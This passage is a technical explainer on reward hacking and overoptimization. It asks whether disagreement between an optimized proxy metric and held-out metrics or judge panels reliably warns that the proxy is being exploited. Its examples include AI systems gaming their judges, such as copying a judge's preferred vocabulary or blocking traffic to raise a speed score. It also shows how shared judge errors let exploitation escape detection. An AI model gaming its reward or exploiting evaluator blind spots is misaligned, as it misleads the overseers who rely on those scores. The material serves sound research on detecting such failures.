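# Disagreement between fidelity metrics as an early sign of optimization pressure

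## What it means for measures of the same target to disagree

Developers of machine-learning systems can seldom measure the quality they want directly, so they use a proxy score to train a system or choose among its outputs. As optimization continues, other scores for the same quality often stop agreeing with the proxy. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from training an agent to operate desktop software. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate from the AI judge that supplied the reward rose by 30.1 points, while the pass rate from a rule-based check of the same attempts rose by 5.1 points.

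Engineers who want to read a split of this kind as a warning that the system has begun to exploit the score can easily confuse three questions: whether the system is under optimization pressure, whether the score overstates quality, and whether quality is falling. In the desktop-agent run, the pressure was there by design, and the rules did not support 25 points of the rise in the judge's score. Those figures don't show a decline in quality, though, since the rule-based pass rate also went up. The rules can also be wrong. On a separate set of about a thousand recorded attempts, a different AI judge contradicted the rules 71 times, and a blind human re-check supported the judge more often than the rules.

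### Target quality and its stand-ins

Target quality is what a metric ought to measure, such as how natural a synthetic voice seems to listeners or whether medical advice is sound. The optimized metric, or proxy, is the score that training or selection pushes up. A held-out metric is another measure of the same target that is not used in the optimization. When an experiment uses a stronger or more expensive evaluation in place of target quality, researchers call the result a gold score.

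Many proxies are themselves neural networks. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, one of which a person preferred, and assigns a single number to any new response. An LLM judge is a general language model with instructions to grade. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies rubric-based training in which the judge marks each item on a list of criteria as satisfied or not, and the reward is the weighted share satisfied. The better grader usually stays outside the training loop because of its cost. In that study, the gold judge cost twenty times as much as the training judge, which made it affordable for periodic checks but not for every response. An ensemble, or panel, is a set of reward models or metrics whose scores a developer combines, for instance by taking the average or the minimum.

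*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all such evaluators as lossy compression. Many different outputs share one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same mark. This loss does little harm until something searches for outputs that exploit it, as in Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. The law took its general form two decades later, in writing about accountability and university audits. In model training, "reward hacking" usually means behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the goal, and "overoptimization" means the stage when the proxy still rises while target quality falls.

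### Applying and measuring pressure

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to optimize a proxy. It draws n candidate outputs from a fixed model, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. Reinforcement learning changes the model through many small updates that make high-scoring outputs more likely, often with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If the metric is a differentiable function of a waveform or an image, gradient ascent can change the output directly, without changing any model. The optimizer computes how the score changes with each audio sample or pixel, then adjusts them all to raise the score.

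For best-of-n, the number n is already a measure of pressure. The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized distribution of outputs π and the original distribution π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))], with the average taken over outputs y from π.

The divergence is zero when nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates it with a sampler that keeps drawing until an output falls inside some chosen set. The divergence then equals minus the logarithm of that set's original probability. Ten nats is therefore the pressure applied by drawing until the sampler gets something the original model produces about once in 22,000 draws.

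Best-of-n is roughly like taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a divergence of log n. The formula in general use is a little smaller, log n − (n−1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when repeated outputs are rare. If no single output has probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. Repeats are usually rare in long free-form text, but not in multiple-choice answers.

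KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same change in quality, and a model can drift in directions that don't affect the reward. For gradient ascent on a single recording, there may be no distribution to compare, so experimenters count steps or limit the size of the change instead.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

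Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the standard picture of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses according to which response the gold model scored higher, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

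The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and the starting score set to zero, two short formulas fitted the gold curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that distance, about 7.4 times the KL, so its decline is more drawn out. The reinforcement-learning formula has infinite slope at the origin and probably fails there. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a single α fit every proxy size while β shrank as the proxy grew, so larger proxies peak later. Gao and colleagues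 chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

These are averages over many prompts, and single outputs follow the trend much less closely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of ten candidates was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. The best of 30,000 was a muddled answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gold scores also come from a model, and Gao and colleagues say their set-up doesn't cover the mismatch between their labels and what people actually want.

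The proxy score cannot show the point where the gold score starts to fall. Under best-of-n, the expected maximum of n draws never falls as n grows, whatever happens to quality. In reinforcement learning, the updates are designed to raise the reward, and in these experiments it kept growing roughly in proportion to d after the gold score had peaked. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that plotting reward and KL together, as the usual training dashboard does, gives no signal of the decline. A practitioner's guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), therefore names a separately computed held-out accuracy as the only defence.

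A team could stop at a known KL only if it knew where quality starts to fall for its own proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ties that point to the amount of preference data. In the paper's model, the achievable gain grows like √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL budget, so optimizing much beyond a KL of log M adds no further gain. Ten times the data extends the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats. The law closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It bounds the gain but does not predict how steeply quality drops afterwards.

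Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n increases. That result matters because the gold standard is whether the answer is correct, not a second model's score.

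The rise-then-fall pattern is common but not guaranteed. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner is the bidder who overestimated most. They call the pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, but their theorem shows only that true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Quality could also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors line up with the outputs it scores highly.

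### Three different things called disagreement

The held-out gap is the optimized metric minus a held-out metric, on a common scale and for the same outputs. Its size at any one moment is not very informative. The simplest reason, given by Wahi (2026) in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, is that a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant disagrees with it on every output but ranks all outputs identically, so selecting on the proxy does no harm. Wahi suggests subtracting the gap that existed before optimization. In the desktop-agent run, the judge began 7.4 points stricter than the rules and ended 17.7 points more lenient, so the final gap alone would have understated the shift. A second judge in the same experiments stayed stricter than the rules throughout, so an alarm set to fire when the judge became more lenient than the rules would never have gone off.

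Changes in the gap are more informative. The held-out score falls exactly when the gap grows faster than the proxy. For the desktop agent, the gap grew by 25.0 points and the proxy by 30.1, leaving a small real gain of 5.1 points. In a model that Yang and colleagues trained on medical rubrics, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge could shift a curve up or down but not change its shape. They concede that a bias that varies with the model's style could change the shape, and they went on to check which criteria the training judge was over-crediting.

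*Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning models, compares proxy and true reward using two numbers updated during training. The first is their correlation over a sliding window of recent steps, which stays near 1 in a healthy run and drifts towards 0 or below when the proxy stops tracking the goal. The second is the proxy's gain since the start minus a rescaled version of the true gain, with the scaling factor fitted on the first tenth of training. The correlation also drops without exploitation once both rewards level off, because only noise is left in the window. The second number is reliable only if the first tenth of training was free of exploitation.

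Panel spread is the variance among the scores that several metrics give to one output, when those metrics are also combined into the score being optimized. Its advantage is that it needs no additional evaluator. But every metric in the panel is part of the optimization target, and an error common to all of them leaves the variance unchanged. If the objective also penalizes spread, low spread may only mean that training has reduced it.

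A conflict between aspects arises when two metrics measure different things by definition, such as the accuracy of a medical answer and its clarity. Such metrics can disagree even about outputs that nobody has optimized, and a change that improves one at the expense of the other may be a reasonable tradeoff. It is often impossible to distinguish such a tradeoff from exploitation using the scores alone. Wahi reports a prompt edit that raised one judge's pass rate for the quality of stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision at identifying defects did not change. The text of the prompt showed that the edit had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The scores would also have been consistent with a system that explained itself better and found defects as accurately as before.

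### What a reliable early sign would need

Disagreement is a useful alarm if it produces few false alarms (disagreement without a loss of quality) and few misses (a loss of quality without disagreement), and if it appears before target quality starts to fall. The lead time is the number of training steps, or the amount of search, between the alarm and the start of that fall. Watching for a peak in the gold score can't give early warning, because a peak can be identified only after the score has dropped. Yang and colleagues evaluated every 20 steps, so a decline could have gone undetected for up to 20 steps even if the scores had no noise.

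The held-out gap does open sooner, but the formulas of Gao and colleagues show why it is prone to false alarms. Suppose the proxy score grows as ad, with a larger than α. Under best-of-n the gap is then (a − α)d + βd², which is positive from the first step, long before quality starts to fall at d = α/(2β). The first term would remain even if β were zero and quality never fell. A low threshold on the gap therefore gives early warning but many false alarms, and raising the threshold to avoid them gives up the lead time.

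Measuring the lead time also requires an agreed onset, which is hard to define. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores detectors by the detected step minus a reference step, so early alarms score negative. The reference step depends on the threshold that defines it, and for gradual transitions it is safer to measure the distance to an interval. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a score from direct probes of the model crossed 0.35 near step 124, and the rate of reward hacking reached a sustained 25% near step 164. This apparent lead of 40 steps depends on both cut-offs, although the order held for nearby values of the probe cut-off. The lead also ends where hacking became frequent, and quality may have started to fall before then.

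## How selection on one metric opens a gap to another

Selection itself opens a gap between the metrics at the first step of optimization, long before quality falls. The gap appears even when both metrics are unbiased, nothing is gaming them and quality is improving. Two noisy metrics are enough to derive it.

### Two metrics with independent errors

Let q be the target quality of an output. The optimized metric M₁ and the held-out metric M₂ each equal quality plus an error:

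M₁ = q + e₁ and M₂ = q + e₂

Both errors average zero, and e₂ is independent of q and e₁. A developer now picks outputs for their high M₁. Quality cancels out of the difference between the two metrics, so over the selected outputs

E[M₁ − M₂] = E[e₁] − E[e₂].

Selection on M₁ favours outputs whose first error happens to be high, so E[e₁] becomes positive, while E[e₂] stays at zero because e₂ is unrelated to M₁. The expected held-out gap, E[e₁ − e₂], therefore equals the overstatement, E[M₁ − q], even though the developer never observes q. This argument requires the second metric's errors to be unrelated to the first's, because an error common to both would cancel out of the gap. It holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or e₁ depends on quality.

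If q, e₁ and e₂ are normal with variance 1, M₁ has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the candidate with the highest M₁ out of 100 scores about 3.55 on that metric. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of M₁, so on average each accounts for half of any high score. The winner therefore averages about 1.77 on both q and M₂. With 10,000 candidates, the winner averages about 5.45 on M₁ and 2.72 on both q and M₂.

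Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates widens the gap from 1.77 to 2.72 and raises quality by the same amount. The wider gap shows stronger selection pressure and a larger overstatement, but a developer who took it as a sign of decline would stop a search that was still finding better candidates.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this overstatement its name in decision analysis. If a decision maker makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is, on average, worth less than its estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at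 least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own, and the best option's excess averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

If all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. Equal options are the worst case, because choosing among them gains nothing. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. With a spacing of two standard deviations, the choice is right 92% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.21. The original article printed these two overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected.

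Someone can thus choose well nearly every time and still overestimate the payoff. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, likewise describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate of the payoff that doesn't imply a bad decision.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that rewrite a language model's instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test set. The errors in that score come largely from which items are in the set, so accuracy on fresh items serves as a second metric with nearly independent errors. When the prompt optimizer GEPA selected on 16 items, the score it selected on rose by 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, while accuracy on 600 held-out items rose by 19.2. On customer queries to a bank, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. On the GSM8K mathematics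 problems, which the model already solved 95% of the time, the score rose by 6.2 points and held-out accuracy fell by 0.9.

The reported gains therefore exceeded the real ones by 19.6, 17.6 and 7.1 points. The run with the largest excess also had the largest real improvement, and the run with the smallest excess was the only one that got slightly worse, so ranking the three runs by the size of the gap would have put them in the wrong order of concern.

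When the noise comes from the judge, a developer can have the judge score each candidate several times and hold some scores out of the selection. Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that a fixed set of K scores per candidate allows an unbiased estimate only for a policy that selects on fewer than K scores. But this estimates the judge's average score, not quality. Repeated scoring averages out the judge's inconsistency but keeps its systematic preferences, so the check can miss most of the overstatement if those preferences are wrong.

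### Why correlation falls among the best outputs

Selection also lowers the correlation between the two metrics, which seems a natural alternative to the gap because it doesn't depend on units. In the worked case, M₁ and M₂ have a correlation of 0.5 across all outputs but only about 0.18 among the top 1% on M₁.

Statisticians call this range restriction. The top 1% have similar scores on M₁, with less than a tenth of the original variance, while M₂ still varies almost as much as before. The remaining differences in M₁ are too small to predict much of the variation in M₂. If ρ is the original correlation and u is the standard deviation of M₁ after selection divided by its standard deviation before, the new correlation under normal distributions is

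ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²).

Here u is 0.31, and nothing has exploited the metric. The average quality of the selected top 1% is 1.9 standard deviations above that of ordinary outputs.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the correlation between a measure and the true goal among the top scorers. When errors are normally distributed, this correlation tends to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. In the worked case, the correlation between M₁ and quality drops from 0.71 to 0.30 in the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call it "benign" when the correlation vanishes but quality still rises. They prove that this also happens when quality and error are correlated, if both are normally distributed and quality varies more than error.

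The slope of the relationship is more stable. In the worked case, one extra point on M₁ predicts an extra half point on M₂, both among all outputs and among the top 1%. Selecting on M₁ determines which values of M₁ remain, but doesn't change the average M₂ at each value. If the slope does change, something other than range restriction must have caused it.

### When quality stops following the score

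If e₁ is independent of quality, selecting on M₁ cannot lower average quality below the candidate pool's, because a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass a given threshold. As the threshold rises, average quality can still rise and then fall back to the pool's average, depending on how often very large errors occur.

Suppose an output must score 10 on M₁, and quality q and error e₁ are both normal with variance 1. A score made up of 5 points of quality and 5 of error is e²⁵ times as likely as one made up of 0 points of quality and 10 of error. High scores therefore usually contain substantial quality. The opposite is true if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. A single huge error is then far more likely than a moderately large error combined with unusually high quality, so the highest-scoring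 outputs are of ordinary quality.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results for errors that are independent of quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the threshold on the score rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, average quality returns to its level before selection, an outcome the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

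Heavy tails also make KL divergence a weaker measure of pressure. A policy (the rule by which a system produces its outputs) could give a total probability of c/t to outputs with rewards above t, which adds roughly c to the average reward, however large t is. The resulting KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of how much more likely those outputs have become. With heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. The proxy can therefore increase enormously while the KL divergence barely changes. This can't happen when the error has a limited range, because Wahi shows that the average gap can then change by at most W√(KL/2), where W is the width of that range.

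Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light ones. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. Searching directly for high-scoring token strings produced extremely improbable text with only small gains in score. Errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality should not cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on quality, though the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails.

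A metric's error can do harm if it depends on quality, even when it averages zero at every level of quality. In one of the paper's examples, the metric is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where it has a large normal error. Extreme scores therefore come almost entirely from that middle band. The score can rise without limit while the average quality of the selected outputs stays within one standard deviation of the mean.

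For jointly normal quality and error, the formula of Majka and El-Mhamdi gives the amount of quality that comes with each point of the score:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

In this formula, a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the formula gives 0.5, as in the worked case. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it gives −0.25, so quality falls from the start of selection and the gap grows by 1.25 points for every point gained on the proxy. The paper excludes this case because it requires quality to vary more than the error. A noisy metric whose largest errors favour bad outputs would be an example of the excluded case.

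Light tails do not protect against such dependence. In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors occur mainly on low-quality outputs. Quality falls to its minimum as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

Quality can also decline under independent, light-tailed errors if the candidates are worse than the system they would replace. Hu and Tang found that, after the first rewrite of a simple instruction, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current one. Suppose a proposal lowers quality by one point, the measurement has normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the system accepts the proposal only when the measured change is positive. The accepted cases then show an average gain of about half a point, although quality has fallen by one. Repeatedly accepting such proposals could keep lowering quality. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered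 runs on the banking task, loops with 16 test items had measured gains of 12.5 points but ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, a loss too small to distinguish from no change.

### The share of a gain that the held-out metric confirms

The gap widens in all of these cases, but they differ in how much of each further gain on M₁ also appears on M₂. When M₁ rises between two stages of optimization, the confirmed share is the change in M₂ divided by the change in M₁. If the errors of M₂, the held-out metric, are independent, quality is falling exactly when the expected confirmed share is negative.

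With normal, independent errors the share is constant:

h = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e₁))

In the worked case the share is 50%, whether the developer searches a hundred candidates or ten thousand. Hu and Tang derive the same ratio for the winner's advantage over the other candidates in its round. With 16 test items, held-out data confirmed between 1% and 51% of that advantage, depending on the task and model. So the share also shows how much of the apparent progress is noise.

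A share that falls as pressure increases can give some warning. Wahi constructs an example with five possible outputs, in which the two rarest have the highest proxy scores but low true rewards. The rewards and probabilities are known exactly, so it is possible to calculate the results of best-of-n selection at each doubling of the number of candidates:

| Candidates | Proxy score | True reward | Gap | Share of the latest proxy gain confirmed |
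|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 | – |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 84% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 44% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.23 | −69% |

True reward peaks at eight candidates, when the gap is only a tenth of the scale. Each doubling up to that point has improved quality, but the share has already fallen from 97% to 44%. A 44% share would be unremarkable in the normal case, where the share never changes. Here, the decline shows that the latest gains are of a different kind from the earlier ones.

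This warning depends on which outputs the metric misjudges. Wahi's second proxy overrates the most common output. Its gap is 0.44 before any selection, and increasing the candidates from one to two lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. The share is negative from the first measurement, so the warning has no lead time.

The share can also fall without any harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a goal with an upper limit, measured with an exponentially distributed error. Past a certain threshold, further selection raises the score while quality stays level, so the share drops to zero. An alarm at that point would strictly be false, but stopping there would sacrifice no quality.

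Noise is a bigger practical problem, because the share is a ratio of two changes that are often small. Hu and Tang re-scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the optimizer had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. They estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take several hundred items.

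### Gaps that come from offsets, units and definitions

A constant offset in the proxy is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of outputs. A change of units is harder to recognize because if M₁ = 2q, the proxy ranks all outputs perfectly, but its gap to an accurate held-out metric widens with every real improvement.

Wahi defines the signed proxy gap as the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. Subtracting the gap that existed before optimization removes an offset between the two rewards, but the result still depends on their units. Wahi therefore recommends reporting both rewards as well as their difference.

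Adding a constant to either metric doesn't change the confirmed share, but changing a metric's units does. For example, M₁ = 2q is a perfect proxy, yet its share is 50%, the same as the noisy metric's in the worked case. A developer can account for this by estimating the slope of M₂ against M₁ on ordinary outputs before optimization starts. That slope reflects both the units and the usual noise, so a later share well below it is a reason to investigate.

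Two metrics can also diverge because they reward different things. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines prompt optimization for detecting toxic text in several languages. The optimizer chose among candidate prompts by their balanced accuracy in the worst-performing group. After a correction for noise, no candidate was detectably better than the chosen prompt on that measure. However, another candidate scored 0.024 higher on accuracy for the worst-performing class.

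### Reward hacking as a loss against a reference policy

A gap or a weaker correlation is therefore not enough to show that optimization has done harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. The proxy must first correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces, which excludes measures that were never reasonable proxies. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

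In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when cars drive normally. A policy trained to maximize average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but the correlation broke down under the optimized one.

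The broken correlation explains the failure, but the definition of hacking also requires quality to fall below its starting value. Without that requirement, ordinary range restriction would count as hacking, because it can also weaken a correlation. The definition is also stricter than that of overoptimization, which begins once quality passes its peak.

A correlation under the reference policy gives only a limited guarantee about optimized outputs. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case by considering every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In units of the true reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, the improvement is at least

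r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

Here g is the proxy's gain, measured in standard deviations of the proxy, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. Selecting the top fraction α of outputs gives χ² = 1/α − 1.

In the worked case, the correlation between M₁ and quality is 0.71. The formula guarantees an improvement from selecting the top quarter of outputs, but not from selecting the top fifth. For the top 1%, it permits a loss of 4.9 standard deviations, although independent normal errors with the same correlation would produce a gain of 1.9. The difference comes entirely from how the errors are distributed among the highest-scoring outputs, which a single correlation coefficient does not measure.

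Both papers turn their bounds into training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty based on χ² from the proxy reward. In the traffic simulation, this brought the true reward to −1,150, better than the reference policy. Liu and colleagues train directly against the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation, r, and their policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the χ² penalty. They had no principled way to choose r, so they searched over candidate values and settled on 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for a simulation of blood-sugar control. No value of r gives a guarantee for behaviour that the reference policy never produces, so a developer would have to score those outputs with a separate metric.

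## Why shared errors leave no trace in disagreement

A separate metric measures the overstatement correctly only if its errors are unrelated to those of the optimized metric. Metrics for the same target often have related errors. For example, two reward models may have learned from the same preference data, or two language-model judges may both reward a confident tone.

### Shared and private error

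The error of metric j on a given output has two parts:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

The shared error c is the part of the error on that output that is common to all the metrics, and the private error uⱼ is the part specific to metric j. Suppose that both average zero and are independent of each other and of quality, and let ρ be the fraction of each metric's error variance that comes from c. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two metrics' errors.

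The gap between the optimized and the held-out metric is u₁ − u₂, because quality and shared error cancel. Selection on M₁ raises the shared error c and M₁'s own error u₁ in proportion to their variances, so the gap is only 1 − ρ of the overstatement. In the worked case, where quality and error have equal variance, the best of 100 candidates scored 3.55 on M₁, half of it quality and half error. With ρ = 0.5, shared error makes up 0.89 of the 1.77 points of overstatement. M₂ also contains that shared error, so the winner averages 2.66 on it and the gap is 0.89. With ρ = 1, the overstatement is still 1.77, but the gap is zero.

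Shared errors also make other checks look better than they should. When the two metrics' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the correlation between the metrics across all outputs is 0.75, up from 0.5 with independent errors. The share of the optimized metric's gain that also appears in the held-out metric rises from 50% to 75%, although quality still makes up only half of each gain. A developer who picks a held-out metric because it correlates well with the optimized one may therefore be picking it for its shared errors.

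Shared error can also hide a decline in quality. In the earlier example of a noisy metric whose largest errors favoured bad outputs, each extra point of score came with 0.25 points less quality and 1.25 points more error. If the held-out metric shares half of that extra error, it rises by 0.375 for each point on M₁, so the confirmed share is positive even though quality falls.

### Selecting on a panel's average

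Developers who optimize the average of several metrics can monitor the spread of the scores, hoping that the metrics will disagree about an exploited output. Quality and shared error move every score equally, so they cancel out of the spread. Only the deviations uⱼ − ū remain, where uⱼ is the private error of metric j and ū is the average private error.

The mean score of a panel of J metrics is q + c + ū. Suppose the errors are normal and exchangeable, meaning that every metric has the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. If the private errors uⱼ have variance s², the covariance of uⱼ with ū and the variance of ū are both s²/J. The covariance of uⱼ − ū with ū is therefore zero, which implies independence because the variables are jointly normal. The spread of the scores is then independent of their mean, so however strictly a developer selects on the mean, the metrics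 disagree about the selected outputs as much as they do about random ones.

For a panel of five metrics, with quality and each metric's error both having variance 1, the numbers are:

| Shared fraction ρ | Expected panel spread | Overstatement, best of 100 | Overstatement, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 2.56 |

The spread in each row is the same for a random output as for the best of 10,000. Across rows, the panel with the most disagreement overstates quality the least, because averaging removes most of its error.

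The result depends on its assumptions, but moderate departures from them change it little. If one metric has six times the private variance of the other four, with the same total, best-of-100 selection raises the spread from 0.40 to about 0.43. Heavy-tailed private errors would have a larger effect, because a very high mean would often come from one metric's extreme score. Selecting on the panel's minimum instead of its mean favours outputs on which the metrics agree, which lowers the spread.

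In the normal, exchangeable case, the spread can rise only if the private errors grow. This may happen when training moves a model towards outputs unlike those the metrics learned from. If the private variance in the middle row of the table doubles, the spread doubles to 0.80, but the overstatement at 100 candidates rises only from 1.19 to 1.35. If the shared variance doubles instead, the overstatement rises to 1.90 while the spread stays at 0.40. A rising spread is therefore evidence that the outputs have become unlike those the metrics learned from, but it is a poor measure of how far the score now overstates quality.

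### What scores alone cannot identify

Afrin and Shihab (2026) explain this geometrically in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They treat the errors of J judges on one output as a vector with J entries and split it into two perpendicular components. One lies along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and has the average error in every entry. The other contains each judge's deviation from that average. Averaging the judges' scores removes the deviations but keeps the average error. Disagreement depends only on the deviations, so the average error doesn't affect it.

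If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between judges is ρ, the variance of the mean error ē and the expected disagreement D are

Var(ē) = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

E[D] = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The expected disagreement and the error variance left after averaging add up to σ², so the expected disagreement is the part of the error variance that averaging removes. A developer who knew σ² could subtract the disagreement to find the remaining error, but calculating σ² requires knowing the true quality.

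The second formula also assumes that the judges have no separate offsets for particular prompts. If one judge is stricter than the others about every answer to a question, disagreement on that question goes up. The offset applies to all the answers, so it can't change which one wins, but it can cause a false alarm. Putting the judges on a common scale overall doesn't remove the offset.

Afrin and Shihab then prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error. Let h be any quantity that varies between outputs and averages zero. Adding h to each output's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error on that output changes both the quality and the shared error, but every score stays the same, and so does every statistic calculated from the scores.

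In the two-metric case with ρ = 0.5, both metrics have variance 2 and their covariance is 1.5. The variances and covariance would be the same if quality had variance 1.5 and each metric had only private error, with variance 0.5. Best-of-100 selection would overstate quality by 1.77 in the first case, where half the error is shared, and by 0.89 in the second. More scores from the same two metrics could not distinguish these cases. In a more extreme case, h equals minus twice quality's deviation from its average, so the outputs keep their scores but their true ranking is reversed. Developers have good reasons to dismiss that possibility, but those reasons come from outside the scores.

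Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they assess diagnostic tests for a disease that has no definitive test. The usual method assumes that the tests err independently among patients with the same true condition. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that tests based on the same biological principle violate this assumption. If the model includes a term for the dependence, the data don't contain enough information for a unique estimate.

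Additional assumptions can make up for the missing information. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model judges' scores as a mixture of quality and shared confounders, such as a preference for long answers. Under certain conditions on how these factors affect the judges, the method can separate them without labels. Separation doesn't show which factor is quality, so by default the method treats the one behind the strongest shared variation as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced aggregation error by up to 26.8%. The default is riskier under optimization, because an exploit that all the judges reward could become the strongest source of shared variation. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples where the default may fail.

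### How much error a search can exploit

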